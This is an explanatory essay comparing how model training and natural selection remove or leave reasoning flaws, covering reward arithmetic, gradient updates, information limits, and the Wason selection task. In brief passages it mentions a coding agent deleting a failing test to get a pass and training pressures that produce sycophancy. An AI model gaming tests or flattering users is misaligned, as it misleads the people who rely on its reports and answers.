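# Which reasoning flaws training can remove from an AI model, and which it leaves

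## What a reasoning flaw is, and what it means to select against one

A reasoning flaw is a lasting tendency to reason in a way that gives wrong or unsupported conclusions in certain kinds of cases. For example, a person might hear that a medical test is 90% accurate and think a positive result means a 90% chance of illness, however rare the illness is. That person will make the same mistake with the next test. Language models have reasoning flaws too, and some closely resemble human ones.

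Natural selection shaped human reasoning over many generations. Training shapes a model's reasoning by adjusting billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, so that its outputs score better. Nobody wrote out the rules of reasoning in either case. Both processes work through a score, so an error that doesn't affect the score can survive indefinitely. Whether training will remove a given flaw therefore depends partly on the flaw and partly on how outputs are scored.

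### The range of flaws

Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed several years of tests on language models and sorted the failures by the kind of reasoning involved and by how the failure appears. The kinds of reasoning are informal judgement, formal logic and mathematics, and reasoning about the physical world. A failure can appear as a weakness across many tasks, a limit within one domain, or an answer that changes when someone rewords the question. Their definition of a failure includes plain factual error, so it is wider than "reasoning flaw" as defined above.

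Some reasoning flaws show up on very simple questions. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son. Told that two people each spend nine hours on home maintenance, models tended to answer "more" when asked whether the second person spends more time, and "less" when asked whether that person spends less. Claude, shown the sequence 6-8-10 and asked for the rule behind it, proposed consecutive even numbers and then tried only sequences that fitted the proposal, a mistake people often make on the same puzzle. Other models solved a word problem about two girls' ages but failed it once the experimenters added an irrelevant sentence about somebody's father.

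Many of these cases come from models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they are a poor guide to what current models get wrong. Newer evidence comes from longer and harder tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) examined 74 low-scoring attempts at accounting tasks by the three best models it tested. Faulty reasoning was the largest category of failure for each model, at 59% for Muse Spark 1.1, 75% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 79% for Claude Fable 5. However, a language model classified the failures, and the category included mishandled data and forgetting. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a set of 56 research tasks, the most common problem noted in GPT-6 Astra's work was a lack of rigour, at 48%. A typical lapse was circular checking, in which the agent tested its result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the test could not expose the mistake.

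### Gaps, slips and goals

Some wrong answers come from missing knowledge rather than a reasoning flaw, and supplying the missing fact fixes them. Song and colleagues describe a case where the knowledge was present and the answer was still wrong. A model could work out tangents in a right-angled triangle, and it correctly answered that the tangent of 90° does not exist. But when asked for the tangent of the triangle's right angle, it gave 24/7.

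Reasoning flaws are harder to distinguish from missing knowledge when a model has to gather its own facts. *RoboQuest* (2026) traced failures on physical tasks to the earliest breakdown that the agent did not recover from. For GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, missing evidence accounted for 38–41% of failures and wrong decisions for 25–34%. The same models carried out the physical skills reliably when the experimenters supplied the hidden information, which suggests a lack of knowledge. But some of the missing-evidence failures probably reflect reasoning flaws too, because a habit of acting before looking is itself a reasoning flaw.

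A slip is a single error that would probably not recur on a second attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a way to measure the difference. They put the same question to a model at least 30 times and split its error in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, such as a preference for one particular wrong option, while variance is the part that varies. In the models they tested, among them Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the model reasoned, which suggests that many failures on long tasks are slips. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found the opposite pattern on a narrower problem, diagnosing failed AI training runs. After their model learned from 1,200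 worked examples, most of its remaining errors were identical from one sample to the next.

A flaw, like a slip, can produce answers that vary. In one of the survey's examples, a model had to name a man's grandson from a list of fathers and sons in three families. It gave the three grandsons probabilities of 0.33, 0.32 and 0.31. Its answer would change from one attempt to the next, but it consistently fails to join the two facts. The better test for a flaw is the error rate over a whole class of cases, whether or not the wrong answers are the same.

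A harmful goal also differs from a reasoning flaw. The goal is what a model's behaviour aims at, while a flaw is in how the model draws conclusions from evidence. A coding agent that deletes a failing test to get a pass may have reasoned well. Hägele and colleagues treat consistent error as the mark of a wrong objective, but a bad inference made in pursuit of the right objective can be just as consistent, so their measure cannot distinguish the two.

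### What each process scores

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that their offspring inherit some of the differences, and that some of those differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common. Natural selection acts on fitness, which is an organism's expected reproductive success. Accurate reasoning spreads only to the extent that it raises fitness. Selection pressure is how strongly a process favours some variants or settings over others because of how they score.

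A language model has no offspring. Its developers change one set of weights over and over, in several stages.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage. The model receives text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. Training lowers a number called the loss, which at this stage measures how badly the model predicted. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is 0 if that probability was 1, about 0.69 if it was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Gradient descent changes all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the average loss fastest.

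*K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six fully open models from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, shows the scale of this training. The largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 1.9 trillion more of carefully chosen text. During the first part of that second stage, its loss fell from 0.81 to 0.65, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct token rose from about 44% to 52%. Developers once took nearly all such text from human writing. Four of the smaller models trained on 22 trillion tokens, and other models had generated about 10 trillion of the tokens in the team's pretraining data, so people wrote at most a little over half of that corpus.

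The pretraining loss rewards a model for predicting the next token, whether or not the text is true. The K2 Team describe every token as a label for the context before it, so a document containing "2+2=5" has one wrong label among many right ones. They deliberately left most of their machine-written mathematics unchecked, because a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps. This is a reasonable way to teach broad skill, but at the wrong token the loss favours a model that predicts the error.

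Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning, usually uses the same kind of loss as pretraining but different text. Developers supply requests paired with good responses, and the model learns to imitate the responses.

Reinforcement learning replaces imitation with trial and error. The model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and receives a score for its output, called a reward. Training then updates the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two prominent forms. In one, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward reflects what people prefer. Developers seldom have people rate every output. The judge may be a small model trained to predict human taste, as explained in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. The guide also notes that developers often skip this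 stage for tasks whose answers a program can check.

The training method for those tasks is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker can be very crude. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example for school mathematics, a single line of code that extracts the final number, compares it with the known answer, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

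An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also depends on the quality of the steps. Developers can combine them. For example, *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a method that trains first on process-level rewards and then on a reward of 1 or 0 for the final answer.

The stages differ greatly in size and in how much feedback they give. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the computing used for Olmo 3, another open family of models. The base for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, including a first round of fine-tuning, took about 1.12 million GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip). The preference tuning and reinforcement learning that followed took about 97,000, or 8% of the total. Rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Pretraining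 would have supplied a label for each of those tokens, whereas an outcome reward supplies one number for the whole rollout. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that on the hardest current tasks, a pass-or-fail reward carries less than one bit of information per million tokens generated.

The order of the stages also varies. Olmo 3 went through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The K2 Team trained five specialist versions of their largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them into one, and finished with fine-tuning. A flaw reduced in one stage may therefore be scored differently in the next.

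### The expected cost of a flaw

*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as an average. It is the reward averaged over all the training tasks and over the answers the model gives to each, less a penalty if the model drifts far from where it started. Leave the penalty aside, and suppose that a flaw arises in a share *p* of the tasks and lowers the reward there by *d* on average. Then

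expected cost of the flaw = *p* × *d*

and a model without the flaw, but otherwise the same, would earn exactly that much more on average. Take a flaw that arises in 1 task in 1,000 and costs half the reward there, with 1 as the full reward. Its expected cost is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. A model that averages 0.7000 with the flaw would average 0.7005 without it.

The flaw in the example lowers the score by only 0.05 points out of 100. When Sagtani and Garg added 60 steps of reinforcement learning to a model that fine-tuning had already improved, its score rose by 0.22 points, a gain they could not distinguish from zero. The same arithmetic applies to fitness. An error that arises in one life in 1,000 and halves the number of offspring in that life lowers average fitness by 0.05%. Below a threshold that biologists call the drift barrier, a gain in fitness is too small, compared with the effects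 of chance, for natural selection to secure it.

The frequency in this product is the flaw's frequency in training, which can be far from its frequency in use. For example, Olmo 3's developers discarded prompts that the model already passed too often to learn much from. A flaw that spoils one attempt in 1,000 at otherwise easy tasks would occur mostly on the discarded prompts. The other factor is the reward lost, which need not reflect the harm done, since a wrong drug dose and a wrong quiz answer can each lose one point.

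A high product means that correcting the flaw would be worth a lot, but training may still fail to find the correction. One common training method scores each rollout against other rollouts on the same task, and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when every rollout in the group is wrong, the comparison yields no update.

Four cases follow from the formula, and the later sections examine each of them. The numbers here are only illustrations.

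| The flaw is | Share of tasks (*p*) | Reward lost there (*d*) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| costly and common | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| costly but rare | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| without effect on the score | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| favoured by the score | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.02 |

If a model often gets long multiplication wrong and its training is full of checked arithmetic, the flaw loses a lot of reward, which creates strong pressure to reduce it. If the model makes the same mistakes only with an unusual number format, each mistake loses just as much reward, but the total loss is tiny. A flaw has no effect on the score when the answer is right anyway. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), which labels the reasoning in models' responses, calls a correct answer with invalid or irrelevant reasoning a "lucky guess". An outcome reward gives such a response the same score as one with sound reasoning.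 Some of these flaws are shortcuts, rules that give right answers on the training cases for reasons that do not hold in general.

The negative value in the last row means that the flaw earns reward. Human raters have biases, and Song and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on raters' judgements amplifies the same biases in the model. More training on the same score would then make the flaw worse.

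From here on, "selection" refers to both evolution and training, although a population of organisms is very different from a single set of weights. The next section covers how far the comparison holds.

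## How evolution and model training turn failures into corrections

When an animal misjudges a danger and dies, its death slightly changes which genes are common in the next generation. A wrong answer from a language model in training leads to a calculation that changes billions of its weights at once. These two processes share enough mathematics that several researchers describe them as the same kind of process, but they also differ in ways that affect which reasoning flaws survive.

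### From a failure to a changed genome

Some animals may inherit a stronger tendency than others to underestimate how close a predator is. They flee later, and more of them die before breeding, so the gene variants behind the tendency pass to fewer offspring. The next generation has slightly less of the tendency on average. Selection makes these existing variants rarer but doesn't change any animal's genes in response to the mistake. Mutation supplies new variants, but it occurs without regard to what went wrong.

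Biologists predict the size of the change with an equation that Russell Lande introduced in the 1970s. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a review of models of fast evolution, gives the version for a single trait, which in simplified notation is

Δz̄ = G × β, where β = d(ln W̄) / dz̄

Here z̄ is the average value of the trait in the population, and Δz̄ is how much that average changes in one generation. G is the additive genetic variance, which measures how much individuals differ in the trait because of genes whose effects add together. W̄ is the population's mean fitness. The selection gradient, β, is the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness against the average trait. Because of the logarithm, β measures proportional change in fitness. If β is 0.1, raising the average trait by one unit raises mean fitness by roughly 10%. If G is also 0.2, the average moves 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 units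 in a generation.

If G is zero, the average does not change, so a harmful flaw that every individual has to the same degree can last until a mutation produces an exception.

Traits also affect one another. *Selection and the direction of phenotypic evolution* describes the version of Lande's equation for many traits, in which G becomes a table of variances and covariances. A covariance measures how far the same inherited differences affect two traits together. For two traits, the change in the first is

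Δz̄₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Suppose that accuracy in judging distance has a variance of 0.2 and a selection gradient of 0.1, which alone would improve it by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Suppose also that selection favours fast reactions, with a gradient of 0.2, and that the genes for fast reactions tend to reduce accuracy, with a covariance of −0.15. This link changes accuracy by −0.15 × 0.2 = −0.03, so accuracy falls by 0.01 overall even though selection favours it. Biologists often find that traits under selection in the wild don't change, or move in the opposite direction, because they are linked to traits that nobody measured.

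### From a failure to changed weights

Gradient descent replaces the old weights with new ones by the rule

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

The symbol θ stands for the full list of weights, and L is the loss. The gradient, ∇L, is a list with one slope per weight, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The learning rate, η, is a small number that sets the step size. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight whose slope is 0.3 goes down by 0.003, and one whose slope is −0.1 goes up by 0.001. A weight whose slope is zero doesn't change.

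In pretraining, a model fails when it gives a low probability to the token that actually came next. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the model from that token and calculates, in a single pass, how a small change to each weight would affect the token's probability. Training then adjusts each weight in the direction that would have made the right token more likely.

Reinforcement learning has no right token to compare with, only a reward for the whole rollout. *ARCA* (2026), a paper on how to divide credit among tokens, sets out the standard formula for the direction of the update:

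(R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

R is the reward, x is the task, and π is the probability the model gave to each token yₜ of its own answer. The gradient of log π shows how to change the weights to make that token more likely, and the formula adds up these gradients over the whole answer. The baseline, b, is a typical reward for the task, often the average over several rollouts. If two of eight rollouts pass, the average is 0.25. Each passing rollout then gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which makes every token in it more likely, while each failing rollout gets −0.25, which makes its tokens less likely.

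### How closely the mathematics matches

Lande's equation and the gradient descent rule have the same form. Each multiplies a slope by a factor that sets the step size.

| | Evolution | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | average traits of a population | weights of one model |
| Slope | gradient of log mean fitness, upwards | gradient of the loss, downwards |
| Size of step | genetic variances and covariances | learning rate |

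Nothing in nature calculates a slope, so the resemblance needs explaining. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) studies a very simple kind of artificial evolution. The procedure mutates a neural network by adding a small random number to every weight, then measures the loss again. It keeps the mutation if the loss has not risen, and keeps it with probability exp(−βΔU) if the loss has risen by ΔU, where β now sets how strict selection is.

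For every small mutation, there is an equally likely mutation in the opposite direction. Usually one of the two lowers the loss and always survives, while the other raises the loss and sometimes doesn't survive. The average surviving change therefore lowers the loss. Whitelam and colleagues proved that as mutations become very small, this procedure becomes gradient descent with random noise added, at a learning rate of βσ²/2, where σ² is the variance of the mutations. They also tested a stricter version, which rejects every harmful mutation, on a network with 90 weights that had to reproduce a sine wave. The average of 1,000 runs matched a form of gradient descent. Each individual run also has its own noise, including the single run of evolution on Earth.

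In *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023) started from a model that population geneticists use. Their algorithms test each random change separately and keep the best one. They proved that the average result approaches a step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope of the loss from a small batch of training examples. The proof assumes that the number of random changes tried grows towards infinity, the steps shrink towards zero, and the loss is smooth nearby with a nonzero slope.

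The first condition is hard to meet. Backpropagation computes the direction of the gradient in one pass, but a random change rarely points close to it. Kucharavy and colleagues give a formula for the chance that a random change points within a given angle of the gradient. For a network with 90 weights, the chance of being within 60° is roughly 1 in 4 million, and it shrinks rapidly as the number of weights grows.

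A more general argument needs no neural network. Suppose that a genome is a list of continuous numbers, that tiny mutations are equally likely in every direction, that the fitness function never changes, and that a fitter variant is more likely to replace its parent. The gradient is then the only thing that distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step has to follow it. This establishes the direction, but two other features don't match:

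- **Step size.** In plain gradient descent, the step is the gradient times a learning rate that the developer sets. In the evolutionary model, the step depends on how sharply selection distinguishes better variants from worse ones, and that relationship could take many forms.
- **Noise.** The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the choice of training examples. If two weights both matter for the same kind of example, the noise pushes them together. In the evolutionary model, the noise comes from random mutation and pushes each number independently.

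One reply is that an animal also meets only a sample of possible situations, which would produce correlated noise in evolution too. Another is that practical training methods alter the step size in many ways and are still gradient methods. Both replies are reasonable, but they support only the claim that evolution and model training are similar, which is weaker than a proof that they are the same process.

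Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a formula wide enough for the whole family:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force, f, is the slope of performance. M rescales the force in each direction, b covers changes that do not come directly from the slope, such as momentum carried over from earlier steps, and ξ is noise. M is the table of variances and covariances from Lande's equation in evolution, and a constant in plain gradient descent. Frank describes the law as a way of dividing up change, not a hypothesis that evidence could refute, so the fact that both processes fit it is weak evidence that they behave alike.

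In *Direct From Darwin*, Grimmer (2026) similarly objects that Frank's law can classify a training method but cannot show whether any real evolutionary process would produce it. He also objects that Whitelam and colleagues chose which mutations to keep using a rule from physics instead of population genetics. Starting from an asexual population, he derives exactly how much genetic drift, or random change in the frequency of variants, a faithful simulation must include. With that noise added, stochastic gradient descent becomes a valid simulation of evolution. Adam, a more advanced training method, does so only after changes to its momentum term. The result does not cover populations that reproduce sexually, as humans do.

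These results all indicate that evolution and training both proceed by small changes that improve a score, so a flaw that doesn't affect the score can survive in either. They don't show that the two processes correct flaws at similar speeds or leave the same ones behind.

### Blame for the whole organism or for each weight

When an animal dies, selection acts against every gene it carried. If it had an excellent memory but judged distance poorly, its death removes its copies of the genes behind both traits. In an asexual species, the genome passes on almost intact, so good and bad variants stay together for many generations. Sexual reproduction shuffles them, so over time selection can act on each one more separately. Evidence against any one variant builds up only as many animals carry it in many combinations.

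Training traces an error to its causes much more precisely than evolution does. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise that gradient descent calculates, for every batch of text, how a small change in each weight would have altered the predictions. If a few weights produced an error, training can change those and barely alter the rest. This precision is limited because the calculation is exact only for very small changes and uses one batch at a time. Correcting one error can still disturb something else that depends on the same weights.

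In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, the formula above finds a separate slope for every weight but multiplies all the tokens in a rollout by the same number. A sound step in a failed attempt therefore loses probability along with the mistake. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of research agents that work on a task for 5 to 30 minutes. Each run leaves a detailed record of tool calls, reasoning and error messages, but training reduces it to a single score that doesn't show where or why the attempt failed.

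Developers can also train a language model by a method closer to evolution. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* classifies training methods by whether they try out variations in the model's answers or in its weights. The usual reinforcement learning methods keep the model fixed and sample different answers from it. The alternative is to make many copies of the model, change each copy's weights at random, and see which copies do better. Each copy is like an organism because its score applies to all its random changes together.

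Such methods can work well despite the coarse feedback. Kucharavy and colleagues cite experiments from 2017 in which evolutionary algorithms with enough computing power outperformed reinforcement learning on a range of complex tasks. Those experiments predate today's language models, so they don't show which flaws whole-model scoring would leave in a current model.

### Building a learner or setting the finished weights

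Evolution produces brains that learn, but it does not write their conclusions into the genome, and most of what a brain learns is lost when its owner dies. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, estimates that a brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation. Evolution makes one update in that time, which changes only the starting point for the next generation of learners.

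Gradient descent changes the same weights that the model later uses to answer users' questions, and the changes last. If a model has learned a bad rule from its training text, more training can change the rule itself. Evolution cannot change a bad rule that a person learned in childhood. It can only make future children slightly less prone to learn such rules, and only if people who follow the rule have fewer children.

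Pope was answering researchers who expect AI abilities to jump suddenly, as human abilities did once culture took off. He argues that the human jump happened because culture let people pass on learning that had previously been lost when they died. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 of each generation's learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. AI training never lost learning this way, so he expects no similar jump. The argument depends on rough guesses about how much a brain learns per update, but the structural difference between human evolution and AI training does not.

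Developers run something like evolution's outer loop when they compare training recipes and keep the better one, but this is a small part of the effort. Pope doubts that all the tuning of GPT-4's training recipe used as much computation as its final training run.

The human genome is also small. Yudkowsky and Soares put it at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from 2024, take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than 1,000 times as much. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a small genome pushes evolution towards simple, general solutions. For example, evolution could more easily build people who really care about their friends than encode a complete guide to faking it. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns in the weights, so it is under less pressure to find a general solution.

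Training can therefore correct a reasoning flaw in the individual cases that come up and leave the underlying tendency in place. Yudkowsky and Soares went further, with a "wild guess" that the language models of 2024 were mostly huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, though they added that the models of 2025 already seemed less shallow. They also pointed out that evolution has the advantage of being able to try different ways of constructing an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts numbers within a design that people have fixed in advance.

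### Who chooses the test

Training a model is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, while nobody chose the conditions in which humans evolved. People who wanted gentle dogs bred from the gentler animals, and most modern breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Similarly, a developer who discovers a flaw can add tasks that expose it. This raises *p* in the formula for expected cost, which is the share of tasks in which the flaw arises.

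A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while a developer can use gradient descent to compute a correction directly from an error. However, both get good behaviour only in the situations they test. A dog that is calm in every test may still bite in a situation the breeder never thought of. Similarly, developers can't add a training task for a flaw they haven't noticed.

Karpathy, in *The space of minds*, lists the pressures that shape animals and language models. Animals had to keep a body alive in a dangerous world, compete for status and mates, and deal with friends and enemies. Language models get most of their training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then trains them to guess what a task is really testing and collect the reward, and companies choose between versions partly by how many people keep using them. Karpathy connects this last pressure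 to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

He also argues that animals face pressure to be competent at every task because failing at any of them can mean death. A model that cannot count the letters in "strawberry" loses a little reward at most, so its abilities come out uneven. This argument fits the formula for expected cost, but it overstates the pressure on animals. Most of an animal's mistakes are not fatal, and mistakes that rarely affect survival or breeding also create little evolutionary pressure.

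If evolution and training apply different pressures, the errors they leave should differ too. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some areas with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same area. They call this "strange intelligence", as opposed to the "familiar intelligence" of minds that work like ours. They conclude that a bizarre mistake does not by itself show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as being fooled by optical illusions does not show that people lack it. They also caution that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system will do well at anything else.

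Their argument is about what one error can prove about a whole system. It gives no reason to think that strange errors are harmless or that training cannot remove them. The errors are not all strange, either. Karpathy notes that language models remain rooted in human writing, and some of their flaws, such as testing only the examples that fit a favoured rule, are familiar from people.

### How much one failure can teach

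The size of a correction also depends on how much information a failure carries. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability *q*, the result of one attempt carries on average

H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

bits. That is 1 bit when the model passes half the time, 0.47 bits when it passes 10% of the time, and only 0.08 bits when it passes 1% of the time. When nearly every attempt fails, one more failure reveals almost nothing. A pass would reveal a lot, but passes are rare.

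Biologists have argued for decades about how much information natural selection can create per generation. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated a maximum of about 1 bit, defining a generation as the time a population needs to double. He credited selection with log₂(1/*f*) bits when a type of organism grows from a fraction *f* of the population to all of it. For a type that starts at 1 in 1,000, that is about 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that if the population contains only two types, selection has made only one choice between two options, so it cannot have created more than 1 bit.

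*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) defends a limit, which Worden first derived in 1995, on how fast a species can gain information in its observable traits. A species with only blue eyes has 1 bit more of this information than a species split evenly between blue and brown. When each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-term gain is limited to about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring and 2 bits for eight. All of a species' traits have to share this total, so Worden expects the design of the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation.

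In 1999, the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer using a model in which a genome is a string of G bits, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. With mutation alone, the population gains up to about 1 bit per generation. With sexual reproduction, it can gain around √G bits per generation, or 10,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Offspring inherit different mixtures of good and bad bits, so they vary widely in fitness, and selecting the fitter half raises the average substantially.

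Worden mainly objects that fitness does not add up in this way. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs an enzyme for every step, and if one enzyme fails, good versions of the others do not make up for it. MacKay had criticised Worden for assuming that an animal's genes fix its chance of having offspring regardless of its competitors. Worden concedes that his derivation is not a rigorous proof. His objection to simple addition is convincing for closely connected parts, but it does not show that all useful variation depends on every part working.

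Hledík, Barton and Tkačik proved a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (2022). They measure information by how far selection pushes a population away from what chance and mutation alone would have produced. The gain in one generation cannot exceed a limit that grows with the population's size and its variation in fitness. This limit can be far above 1 bit for a large population, so we cannot use it alone to decide between Worden and MacKay. They also found that, for a given variation in fitness, a population gains the most information when selection acts weakly on many places in the genome.

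For reinforcement learning, the equivalent estimate is up to 1 bit per rollout, or attempt at a problem. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* applies this estimate to a training run with 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems, which gives at most 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on about 5.3 million attempts, so it received at most about 5.3 million bits. At 1 bit per generation and 20 years per generation, evolution would need more than 100 million years to accumulate as much. The comparison is rough because information from rewards and information in inherited design are different quantities.

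Thinking Machines, an AI company, also found experimental support for the low estimate. Its researchers froze a model with 8 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to train only a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, with about 3 million weights. This worked as well as training the entire model, as one would expect if reinforcement learning provides little information to store.

Pretraining supplies far more information than pass-or-fail results do. The largest K2-Horizon model had a loss of 0.65 nats, or about 0.94 bits, per token. Even late in its training, an average token carried nearly as much new information as the maximum of one bit from a pass-or-fail result for a whole rollout.

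The amount of information a model receives in training differs from the amount it keeps. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured how much information specific to 2,000 training examples ended up in an adapter. Supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits and reinforcement learning about 57, although both reached the same accuracy. According to the paper, the 1-bit limit does not stop a model from storing answers it produces often, but it does restrict what the model can learn about answers it never produces. This is another reason a flaw that spoils every attempt is hard to correct.

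Reinforcement learning can work well even though reward provides few bits of information. Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, points out that it can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, which pretraining never does. The quantity of information can't be all that matters, because fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts works less well in practice, even though it learns from every token. Beren offers a speculative explanation that most of the information in text is irrelevant to succeeding at a particular task, while every bit of reward is relevant. A few bits are enough when the model is already close to the right behaviour, but far too few to teach it a language from nothing.

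On this account, reinforcement learning should be good at removing a flaw when the model already reasons correctly sometimes and the flaw often makes it miss the reward. Beren assumes for the sake of argument that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. If it does not, training fits the model just as precisely to something they do not want.

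## What natural selection corrected in human reasoning and what it left

Most people find it easy to check whether someone has broken a bargain but fail a four-card puzzle with the same logical form. Psychologists have found many contrasts like this since the 1960s. They agree about most of the results, but not about how much of the pattern comes from natural selection or why selection left the weak spots.

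### The selection task

The British psychologist Peter Wason introduced the puzzle, known as the selection task, in 1966. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* describes a version in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break it. You don't need to turn over the 4, because the rule allows any letter on its other side. Of the first 128 students Wason tested, 5 were right. The most common answers were A and 4 (46%) and A alone (33%). Success rates on the standard version are still typically around 10%, according to *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*.

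Only a case of P without Q breaks a rule of the form "if P, then Q", so the right cards to check are P and not-Q. People usually check P but overlook not-Q.

Everyday content alone doesn't help people much in checking if-then rules. In *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange*, Cosmides and Tooby (2015) report that only 26% of 111 students could check the rule "If a person has Ebbinghaus disease, then that person will be forgetful". But 76% could check a family's rule that any teenager who borrowed the car had to fill the tank, by picking the person who had borrowed the car and the person who hadn't filled the tank.

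Cosmides and Tooby attribute the difference to the history of cooperation. Trading favours benefits both sides, but someone who takes favours and never returns them does even better. Cooperation between unrelated individuals can therefore last only if helpers notice cheaters and stop helping them. Cosmides and Tooby propose that natural selection produced a specialised ability to detect people who have taken a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it.

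They tested the idea by changing details that have no bearing on the logic. Familiarity made no difference. Over 70% of people solved problems with strange rules, such as one that allowed only men with tattooed faces to eat cassava root, when the story presented the rule as a bargain. Fewer than 25% solved them when the story presented the same rule as a description. Performance fell when the rule no longer involved a benefit. When an imaginary law required teenagers to tie a piece of volcanic rock round one ankle before going out at night, 80% of people could check it, compared with 44% when the law applied to taking out the garbage.

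The violator's intentions also affected how well people detected violations. In *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010) point out that an accidental breach harms the victim as much as a deliberate one, so people who wanted to avoid losses should look for both. If the ability evolved to identify cheaters, people should largely overlook accidents, because an accident doesn't show that the person will cheat. In their experiment, 68% of participants chose the right cards when the person in the story had a motive to cheat, and 27% when she was well-meaning but inattentive.

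The ability also appears early and in very different societies. British three-year-olds picked out the picture of a child breaking a bargain 72–83% of the time, but three- and four-year-olds were right only 40% of the time when the rule was descriptive. The Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in a remote part of the Ecuadorian Amazon, detected cheaters as well as Harvard students did.

### Detecting cheaters or understanding the rule

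Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995), in *Relevance Explains the Selection Task*, argue that people's choices in the task come from how they understand language. People treat the rule like any other remark, working out what the speaker means and stopping once an interpretation seems relevant enough. "If there is an A, there is a 7" suggests that some cards have both, so people check the A and the 7. They choose correctly when the context makes the rule a denial that P ever occurs without Q.

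This gave them a way to make the puzzle easy without any cheaters. The combination that would break the rule has to be easy to think of, it has to matter in the story, and somebody needs a natural reason to state the rule. In one story, the prince of an imaginary country insists that it has no serious economic problems and says, "if a person is of working age, then this person has a job". Readers wonder about unemployment, and 70% chose the right cards. Only 25% did when the prince said that people over 65 have no job. The method even worked with a machine that prints letters and numbers on cards. When the story made a misprint both important and easy to picture, 57% succeeded, compared with 38% when it had only one of those features and 5% when it had neither.

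People did not evolve to check printing machines, so their good performance on that version of the selection task shows that success does not require an evolved ability specific to the content. Sperber and Girotto (2002), in *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, accept that people might still have an evolved ability to detect cheaters, but argue that this task can't reveal it. A reader has to understand the story before knowing that it involves a bargain, and by then some cards already seem more relevant than others.

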